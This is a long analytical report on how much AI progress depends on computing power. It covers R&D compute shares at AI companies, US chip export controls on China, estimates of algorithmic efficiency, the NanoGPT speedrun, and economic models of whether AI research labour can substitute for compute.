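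*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) makes similar estimates for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Both disclosed their spending before listing their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute in a year, of which final runs took about 12 percent. MiniMax spent $141 million, of which final runs took about 23 percent. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent, though Denain and Wu regard that as a lower bound.

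These are shares of spending. The shares of actual computation are probably less lopsided, because a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training. Chips sit idle between experiments and after failed jobs, while engineers work hard to keep them busy throughout a final run.

If most of the cost of a new model is spent finding out what works, a company that learns this from its competitors should be able to build a similar model for much less and put a larger share of its compute into final runs. MiniMax's share fits this prediction, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu think three uncertain estimates are too few to draw a conclusion.

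Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) analyses more recent figures, from documents Anthropic published before it sold shares to the public. Serving paying customers took at most 44 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, it took at most 27 percent, while training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude took at least 66 percent. Spending on these internal uses grew about fivefold in a year, to $5.9 billion.

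The filing therefore suggests that Anthropic's research did not run short of computing while the company was limiting its customers' use. But "own use" includes running Claude models that do work for the staff, so some of the increase went to those models rather than to experiments. Anthropic does not disclose how much.

At OpenAI, the share of computing power used for customers grew instead. Research and development took nearly three quarters of the company's compute spending in 2024 but only about half of its compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Because OpenAI's total computing power more than quadrupled over the year, its researchers still had roughly three times as much computing power as before.

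Epoch AI calculates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time. OpenAI passed a million in 2025, so a training run of that size, once at the frontier, had become a large experiment. But final runs have grown too, so a test at a thousandth of full scale needs more chips every year. If a company's research compute triples while its final runs grow fivefold, it can run fewer tests at that relative scale than the year before. It then has to extrapolate from smaller models, which increases the risk of the mistakes described above.

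### What researchers say holds them back

Forethought interviewed its five researchers in March 2024 and asked them to imagine that their company suddenly had 30 AI copies of every employee, each as capable as the original and thinking 30 times as fast, for a total of 900 times as much mental work. The copies would run on their own chips, and the compute for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate. The interviewers asked how much sooner a past project would have finished, and how much faster AI as a whole would advance. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint.

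The table gives their estimates as multiples of the normal speed. The last two columns cover only the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | One past project | AI progress overall | Experiments without bugs | Experiments at smaller scale where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5, later 3 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | about 3 | 1.5 to 2 | more than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 8 to 11, perhaps far more | 20 | 2 to 5 | 10 |
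| 4 | 10 | 10, later about 3 | 2 to 5 | "massively" faster |
| 5 | no estimate | 3, later 5 to 10 | 1.05 | 1.15 to 1.2 |

Even the highest estimate was only a twentyfold speedup in overall progress, from 900 times as much work. All five researchers therefore expected most of the extra labour to be wasted, as Yudkowsky did in his reply to Chollet. But they disagreed about the size of the speedup, with estimates as far apart as threefold and twentyfold, and about how it would change over time. Researcher 4 expected fast gains that would then fade, while researchers 1 and 5 expected the speedup to grow. Gains would fade if the AI workers first used up the improvements that need few experiments, as one interviewee predicted they would.

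The largest disagreement was about how much compute better decisions could save. Researcher 3 guessed that projects could go 10 to 100 times faster if the company allocated its chips and staff better. Researcher 5 put the gain at 5 percent. One view was that laboratories already use their chips very efficiently, especially in large runs. The optimists pointed to subtler waste, such as an experiment that answers a misguided question. Some useful work needs little compute. AI workers could write better instructions for models, build software that helps models use tools, or make many specialised versions of an existing model. One researcher said that a shortage of talent limits this last task more than a shortage of chips does.

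Five people are a very small sample, and Forethought found them through its own professional contacts. Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. Such researchers might play down bottlenecks, yet most of the five named one. They were also guessing about a situation nobody had seen, at a time when AI agents could do little research. And because the imaginary company's compute keeps growing, their answers do not show what would happen if the number of chips stayed fixed.

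A much larger group had given a different answer in 2022, when Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed American AI researchers. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey. The team drew up a list of about 31,000 people, mostly people who had published at leading conferences and in leading journals, and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Of those who completed the survey, 67 percent worked in universities and 29 percent in industry.

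Talent came first on most measures. Ninety percent of respondents said specialised knowledge, talent or skills were very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, while 52 percent said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would hire people first, and about a fifth would buy compute first. They had also dropped projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute, and 43 percent had never rejected a project because they had too little compute. Still, 76 percent had at least sometimes changed a project because of limited compute.

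The two results differ partly because the groups did different work. Most university projects do not involve training a frontier model, and researchers can choose topics that suit the chips they have. One respondent did this deliberately, and said there were "several lifetimes worth of projects" that did not need large amounts of compute. In the survey, the people who used the most compute worried the most about getting enough, and Forethought's interviewees came from the companies that use the most.

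Timing matters too, because CSET collected its answers before ChatGPT came out and before the companies' spending on chips took off. But the same person could have given both answers, because the questions were different. CSET asked what people lacked in their current projects, while Forethought told its respondents to imagine 900 times as much labour and so to name what would run short once talent was plentiful. A researcher who badly needs two more colleagues today may well be short of chips after gaining hundreds of colleagues.

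CSET concluded that governments cannot always speed up or slow down AI research by changing access to compute. Since 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to compute to try to slow its AI research.

### Developers with a tenth of the compute

American export controls have created something like an experiment, because Chinese laboratories do the same kind of work as American ones with far fewer chips. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's figures.

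Exporters have needed an American licence to ship H100s to China since 2022. In late 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, extended them to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate. In May 2026 it confirmed that this includes their foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). BIS had eased its policy on the H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, in January 2026, when it began to consider exports to China case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

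For several years, Chinese companies could also get round the controls by renting chips in other countries over the internet, which the 2023 rule did not clearly forbid. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the largest importers of AI chips, and new data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

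A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end this. It requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre outside the United States that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that share workloads count as one. The rule can also apply to chips already installed, if the owner starts renting them to such a company. Operators that already had Chinese customers need a licence by 17 February 2027, and BIS will decide each case separately.

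The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. With that many chips, a laboratory could finish one of the thousandth-scale training runs described above in about 12 days, but GPT-4.5's final run would take more than 30 years. The rule therefore leaves enough computing for small experiments but not for large tests or frontier training.

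Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary with the measure. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites an Epoch AI comparison from autumn 2026 that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests the gap could grow to nine months. In late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American model scored 65 on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks.

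Model rankings change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, ranked third in the world when it came out in July and fell to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

However, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between the top US and Chinese models at a record low of 3 percent in early October, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The figure compares the top scores on a single benchmark, LiveBench, where a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. A small difference in points can still represent many months of work, and only three of the top 15 models on that list were Chinese. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI,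 writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that benchmarks of general ability always put China months behind. A lag of six to nine months seems the better estimate for late 2026.

The new rule may soon widen this gap. Moonshot has released a major model every six months since July 2025. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, and that data centres in China could not make up the shortfall. Its next flagship model might then not appear until about the middle of 2027. This internal forecast describes the worst case and comes from an anonymous source, and BIS may still grant licences. But it is a rare example of a laboratory estimating how much a loss of computing would slow it down.

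Z.ai is behind schedule on GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In the meantime it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model a quarter that size. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. A company short of chips can still improve its models, though it may have to delay the largest ones.

Chips were only part of the reason for Z.ai's delay. Chinese developers also face new obstacles to distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that these obstacles slow the later training that turns an existing model into an updated release, while losing rented chips hampers the large pretraining runs behind a new flagship.

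Distillation makes it hard to judge how much a shortage of chips holds back Chinese developers. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Z.ai. The White House accused Moonshot of improperly using both Anthropic's Fable model and Nvidia chips to create Kimi K3, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture.

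Epoch AI's examples show that distillation can transfer ability in mathematics better than in science. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller ones. On a test of competition mathematics, R1 scored 97 percent, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 94 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 84 percent. On difficult science questions, R1 scored 72 percent and the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 34 percent. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a laboratory reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less.

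Laboratories also copy each other's methods. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before it answers, several competitors released similar models within months, some using much less training compute. But the leaders can also learn from what Chinese companies publish, and a follower needs time to work out the details and train its own model while the leader keeps advancing.

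The difference in chips is also uncertain, because counts of China's imports leave out rented computing and smuggled chips. About $1 billion worth of banned chips entered China in the few months after April 2025, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. That is nearly three times what MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on R&D compute in a year. Chinese companies also used part of their computing to serve customers, and struggled to do it well. A few days after releasing Kimi K2 in 2025, Moonshot admitted that the model was running very slowly.

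Copying and hidden chips make compute look less important than it is, because they help the laboratories that officially have little. Differences in talent make compute look more important than it is, because some of the American lead may come from better staff rather than more chips. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays even after Epoch AI adjusts for the lower cost of living in China.

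A tenfold cut in compute at every laboratory would probably set AI back by more than the six to nine months in this comparison, because Chinese laboratories have been able to learn from experiments that American companies paid for. If every laboratory in the world had a tenth of its present compute, nobody would have run the most expensive of those experiments, and there would be no stronger model to copy from.

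Chinese developers may have to rely more on their own experiments in 2027 if BIS refuses the licences and American companies keep blocking distillation. Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to train models on its Ascend chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 will be critical for showing whether such systems can sustain long training runs while performing nearly as well as those of the leading Western developers.

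## Getting more from the same computing

A company that cannot get more chips can still get more out of the ones it has, as Z.ai says it did with GLM-5.4. The leading American companies do the same. Most estimates put the yearly gain from better methods between threefold and tenfold, which would make them at least as important as new chips. It is harder to tell whether the gains would continue if computing stopped growing, because developers made nearly all of them while computing was growing fast.

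### What algorithmic efficiency measures

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines *algorithmic efficiency* as the inverse of the training compute developers need to reach a fixed level of performance. If reaching that level took 100 units of compute last year and takes 25 today, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. Compute is measured in arithmetic operations, so faster or cheaper chips do not count as a gain. Better training data does count, which is why Epoch AI prefers the name "software progress".

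Suppose a company never buys another chip, and that with today's methods its chips take 90 days to train a model. If algorithmic efficiency rises threefold a year, the same chips can do the following:

| Years from now | Days to train a model as good as today's | Days today's methods would need to match a new 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | 30 | 270 |
| 2 | 10 | 810 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 2,430 |

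After three years of threefold yearly gains, the company trains as if it owned 27 times as many chips. The world's stock of AI chips would grow about 18-fold in that time at its recent rate of 2.6-fold a year. The choice of estimate matters a great deal, because a sixfold yearly gain would raise the company's multiple to 216 and a tenfold gain would raise it to 1,000.

The last column of the table is based on the assumption that a threefold saving at today's level of performance is also threefold at higher levels. Most estimates depend on this assumption, which may be wrong.

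### Why the estimates differ

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that relates a model's error to its size, data and date, using hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They found that pretraining had become about three times as efficient each year, a 22,000-fold gain over the whole period.

In December 2025 Ho and colleagues published a higher figure, sixfold a year, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. This time they measured performance with a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, they then used data on training compute to separate the gains from larger training runs from the gains from better software. Two other 2025 estimates, one by Aaron Scher and one by Parker Whitfill and colleagues, fall on either side of theirs.

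| Estimate | Part of training covered | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

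Part of the difference comes from what each estimate covers. Epoch AI's tenfold guess includes the training that follows pretraining, where developers have recently made large gains. For example, early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics benchmarks as ordinary models with about ten times the training compute. But reasoning models give longer answers that cost more to produce, so some of the compute saved in training is used for inference instead.

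The ranges are wide mostly because the data is poor. Companies rarely publish their training compute, and few benchmarks stay useful for long, because models soon answer nearly everything correctly. Researchers who compare the compute of equally capable models often have only a handful of cases, so they can mistake differences between companies for progress over time. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute, because the two companies had methods of different quality. Treating that gap as a month of progress would imply that efficiency rises 244-million-fold in a year.

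Statistical models can use more data, but they need stronger assumptions. The 2024 study assumed that every laboratory's software was equally good at any given date. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth as much as nine times too fast. Distilled models add to the problem, because researchers normally count only the compute used to train the small model and leave out the compute used for the large model whose outputs it learned from.

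In the simplest comparison, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 (2020) but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From that difference, Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency grows two- to fivefold a year. Forethought's estimate of a doubling every six months, or fourfold a year, falls within that range. A gain of several times a year is therefore likely, though nobody can say with confidence whether it is threefold or tenfold.

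At the higher figure of tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. That is surprising, because the two designs are still recognisably similar. Epoch AI's two explanations are that developers now train on much better data and that some inventions save more compute the larger the model.

### The falling price of a fixed score

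In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the cost of using a finished model rather than training one. For five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, they tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score over time. It fell by about 47 percent every quarter, or 13-fold a year.

In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fall fastest for new abilities, by about 75-fold a year at first and less than fivefold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Earlier estimates varied even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found yearly drops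 of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and about threefold on another.

Prices also reflect cheaper chips, competition and the losses investors will bear, so the 13-fold figure is not an estimate of algorithmic efficiency. The figure matters because AI researchers, like those in Forethought's toy model, would run on inference compute. If even a third of the yearly fall in price came from better software, a company with a fixed stock of chips could still run several times as many AI researchers every year.

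### What the companies' own data show

Outside estimates depend on guesses about training compute, but in late 2026 two companies published their own data. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a history of the company's pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text at the end of pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

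Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically guessed higher, so they had underestimated how efficient the models were. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an October 2025 article in Transformer, calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10<sup>27</sup> operations for pretraining alone if OpenAI had kept increasing the size of its models at the old rate. OpenAI instead used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

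Kaplan compared pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives the figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

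GPT-4o and o1 were equally good at predicting text, but o1 scored far higher. GPT-4.5 predicted text best of the four models but scored below both reasoning models. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also scored progressively higher (130, 133 and 140), though they were nearly equally good at predicting text.

Kaplan's explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, can greatly raise ability without changing the pretraining loss. But reinforcement learning also uses compute, so some of the improvement may come from longer training rather than better methods.

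These figures count against the view that progress needs ever larger training runs, but they do not show that it could continue on a fixed stock of chips. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic's spending is consistent with that. While most of its training runs stayed below 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the company's spending on compute for its own work grew about fivefold in a year. Anthropic may have needed the extra compute to discover the methods that kept its training runs small.

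### Inventions that pay off only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They started with ablations, experiments in which they replaced single parts of a small modern language model with older versions and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer parts reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

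The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results gave an expected 21.7-fold efficiency gain for the modern model over an LSTM, the kind of network that language researchers used before 2017, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The team then included other researchers' estimates for improvements it had not tested, such as better data, which brought the total to about 76-fold and left a factor of almost 300 unexplained.

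The ablations had all used small models, so the team next trained LSTMs and modern Transformers, the design behind today's language models, at a range of sizes. At a fairly high error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match the Transformer. At a lower error, which takes more compute to reach, it needed 29 times as much.

Scaling laws explain why such a gap can widen. Suppose the part of a model's error that compute can remove is *a*/*C*<sup>α</sup> with the old method and *b*/*C*<sup>β</sup> with the new one, where *C* is training compute. To match what the new method achieves with compute *C*, the old one needs more by a factor of

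(*a*/*b*)<sup>1/α</sup> × *C*<sup>β/α − 1</sup>.

If the exponents α and β are equal, the second term is 1 and the saving is the same at every scale. If β is 30 percent larger than α, the saving doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. In that case, an invention that saves a factor of 10 in a small run saves a factor of 80 in a run a thousand times larger.

If a company increased its compute tenfold every two years, this saving would double every two years, even if nobody invented anything new. If the company stopped buying chips, the saving would stop growing. Part of what researchers measure as yearly progress in algorithms may therefore come from growth in compute.

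Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and could account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. Three factors make up nearly all of it:

- the change from LSTMs to Transformers, 352-fold;
- the change from "Kaplan" to "Chinchilla" scaling, 3.7-fold;
- all the improvements that help equally at every scale, 2.6-fold.

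Chinchilla scaling is a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Earlier developers had followed a 2020 formula by Kaplan and colleagues and made their models too large for the amount of data, a mistake that wasted more compute as models grew. Together the first two factors make up 88 percent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The team estimates that a decade of algorithmic progress brought perhaps a 20-fold gain for someone who trained with only 10<sup>16</sup> operations throughout. Moore's law, the steady improvement of ordinary chips, would have brought a 32-fold gain over the same decade.

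If most progress comes from this source, a shortage of compute slows it in two ways. Developers cannot get the full benefit of the inventions they already have, and they have trouble recognising new ones, because a useful invention can fail a small-scale test, as the new optimizer did in the earlier example.

The exact numbers are uncertain for two reasons. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10<sup>17</sup> operations, so the result for 2023 extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. A small error in an exponent changes the answer a lot over that range. The LSTMs may also have performed badly because few people have worked out how to scale them, whereas researchers spent years learning this for Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

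The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning, reinforcement learning and experiments on data. Epoch AI points out that models improved considerably in the following years without much growth in training compute, which a theory based on scale alone cannot explain. Epoch AI thinks better data explains the improvement more easily. Kaplan's figures from inside Anthropic strengthen the objection.

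Scale-dependent inventions also do not always need more compute than a company already has. If researchers found a successor to the Transformer tomorrow, a laboratory with enough compute for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would immediately get the full saving available at that size. It would need new chips only to get the further saving from larger runs. Epoch AI suspects that such inventions are hard to find, since otherwise people would have found them, but it does not rule out that a large number of AI researchers would do better.

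Gundlach and colleagues therefore give a good reason to expect slower efficiency gains on a fixed stock of chips, but no reliable estimate of how much slower.

### A contest on eight chips

The NanoGPT speedrun shows what people can achieve on fixed hardware. It is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Every contestant uses eight H100s and the same web text, and must reach the same error. The contest started from a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest version of GPT-2.

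METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do, examined the first 77 records (METR, 2026). Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. By summer 2026, contributors had set 82 records and made training 33 times faster, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

METR sorted the records by where the idea came from. Techniques that contributors took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Ideas they adapted from other work made it another 3.0 times as fast, and ideas they invented themselves another 1.6 times. Most of the early records brought the code up to date with published research. One came from switching to a newly released software library, which made training 30 percent faster. From January 2025 on, a third of the records contained something new.

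The contestants kept using the same chips, but they borrowed many of their best ideas from a field whose computing was growing fast. The field also took ideas from the contest, such as the Muon optimizer, which a contributor invented for the third record and which later helped to train Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5.

The speedup is also only partly a gain in algorithmic efficiency, because contestants save time both by using fewer operations and by keeping the chips busier. Since 2019, the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 on the same hardware has fallen about 700-fold. In separate analyses, Whitfill and Gundlach both found that the number of operations fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Over seven years that is a 27- to 41-fold reduction, so nearly half of the 700-fold gain, on a logarithmic scale, is probably not algorithmic efficiency in the strict sense. The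 yearly rate is also well below the estimate of threefold a year for the field as a whole, as Gundlach's theory predicts for very small models.

In July, METR (2026) estimated the cost of the human contributors' progress. Two of the most productive contributors told METR, in effect, that a further 1 percent of speed takes about 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that fail. An AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record gave a similar figure. At $150 an hour, each 1 percent gain costs roughly $2,500. Doubling the speed takes about 70 such gains, or $175,000 worth of labour if the cost of each gain stays the same.

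METR calls the figure highly uncertain. But it also found that the effort behind each successful contribution had stayed fairly stable since January 2025. This surprised METR, because people should find the easy improvements first. On this small problem, at least, more than a year of work on fixed hardware had not clearly increased the effort needed for the next improvement.

METR then let AI agents continue from record 78, in six runs with budgets of around $10,000 each. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, which people could have achieved with less than $4,000 worth of labour. Stronger models had already come out by the time METR published, so agents can probably do better now. In most of the runs, experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost. METR partly blames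 its own setup, because the agents had constant access to four machines full of H100s and used them wastefully.

Human contestants in the speedrun can run almost as many experiments as they want. One attempt takes eight chips for less than two minutes, which costs about 40 cents at $2 per chip per hour. Repeating it a hundred times to rule out luck would cost about $40. By contrast, a test at a thousandth of the scale of GPT-4.5 costs more than $400,000. The speedrun is therefore good evidence that researchers can keep finding improvements on fixed hardware when tests cost almost nothing, but much weaker evidence that they can do so at a frontier laboratory, where tests are expensive.

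## Whether more research effort can replace computing

If AI gave a frontier laboratory a thousand times as many researchers, they would still have to share its existing chips to run experiments. They might spend most of their time waiting for chips, or they might choose their experiments so well that they needed to run far fewer. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. Estimates of σ for AI research run from about zero to 2.6. Software-only acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up on a fixed stock of chips, is close to impossible at the low end of this range and plausible at the high end.

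### The substitution formula

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for combining two inputs:

*F* = [γ*K*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − γ)*L*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

- *F* is research effort, the combined effect of the two inputs.
- *K* is experiment compute.
- *L* is labour, the amount of thinking that people or AI systems do.
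- γ (gamma) is the weight of compute, a number between 0 and 1.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution.

The elasticity σ is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company increases its compute per researcher when researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. At σ = 0 the company never changes the mix, because extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute. Economists call the two inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. At exactly 1 the formula would divide by zero, so they use its limit, *F* = *K*<sup>γ</sup>*L*<sup>1−γ</sup>.

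In this example, today's compute, labour and research effort each equal 1, and compute and labour have equal weight. The table shows the company's research effort, as a multiple of today's, when labour is multiplied and compute stays fixed.

| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
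| No limit | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling |

With ten times the labour, the three cases give similar figures, so a company that measured the effect of its first tenfold increase would have trouble telling which case it was in. With 100,000 times the labour, the highest figure is more than 50 times the lowest. When σ is below 1, the exponent on labour is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. The remaining compute term sets a ceiling of about 6 in the first case and 32 in the second.

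Equal weights are a convenient assumption. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, the weight of an input equals its share of spending, and they cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of training models. If compute has a weight of two thirds, the ceilings fall from 5.7 to 2.8 and from 32 to 7.6. At σ = 1 there is still no ceiling, but ten times the labour yields only 2.2 times the effort.

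Forethought interviewed five people, whose answers fit values of σ below 1. Most expected 900 times as much labour to make AI progress 3 to 20 times as fast, which corresponds to a σ between about 0.62 and 0.93 if speed is proportional to effort and the weights on labour and computing are equal.

### When progress feeds on itself

A ceiling on effort does not by itself say whether progress speeds up, because ideas also get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu therefore add a second equation, in which algorithms improve at the rate

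θ*A*<sup>φ</sup>*F*<sup>λ</sup>

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and θ (theta) is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, and it is lower the more parallel researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) describes the supply of ideas. Above 1, each proportional improvement is easier to find than the last, and below 1 it is harder.

Suppose AI systems can fully replace human researchers. Better algorithms then let the same chips run more of them, so labour grows along with *A*. The growth rate of *A* rises without limit under these conditions:

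| Elasticity | Condition for software-only acceleration |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |
| σ = 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

If σ is below 1, more research effort can raise progress only up to a ceiling, so growth can keep rising only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, because a fixed number of human researchers could then already have produced an explosion. Economists have found that ideas get harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. If σ is above 1, there is no ceiling, and acceleration requires only that the AI workforce grow fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. The same is true if σ equals 1, except that extra labour counts only in proportion to its weight in producing research.

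These conditions describe the long run, and Forethought's toy company shows what can happen before then. Its AI researchers ran no experiments, and its progress sped up on a fixed stock of chips even though each doubling of efficiency took 1.5 times as many papers as the last. If the researchers do need experiments, and experiment compute is fixed and has half the weight in producing research, successive doublings take 2, 2.1 and 2.3 months even at σ = 1, so progress slows down.

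The next table shows how many months each doubling takes if ideas are a little easier to find, so that each doubling requires only 1.3 times as many papers as the last.

| Doubling of efficiency | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Second | 1.88 | 1.86 | 1.84 |
| Third | 1.86 | 1.77 | 1.69 |
| Fourth | 1.92 | 1.73 | 1.55 |
| Fifth | 2.06 | 1.73 | 1.43 |
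| Sixth | 2.29 | 1.76 | 1.31 |

At σ = 0.71 the company speeds up for three doublings of efficiency and then slows down. At σ = 0.83 it speeds up for five, by which time efficiency has risen 32-fold. In this example, then, an elasticity below 1 allows progress to accelerate for a while but not forever. Even at σ = 1, the company slows down if compute has a weight of two thirds, because doubling the workforce then raises effort only 1.26-fold, which is less than the 1.3-fold rise in papers.

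### Estimating σ from what AI companies buy

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. The headcounts came from a business database and the wages from company accounts, job advertisements and salary websites. For compute, they used Epoch AI's estimates of training runs and the rental prices of the chips each company was probably using. They then estimated how compute per employee changed when wages rose relative to the price of compute.

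Their first model measures experiment compute in operations. The second counts near-frontier experiments, which grow in size as the largest models do. It calculates this count by dividing a company's experiment compute by its training compute, then multiplying by a fixed number that reflects how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments.

| Data used | σ, counting operations | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
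|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
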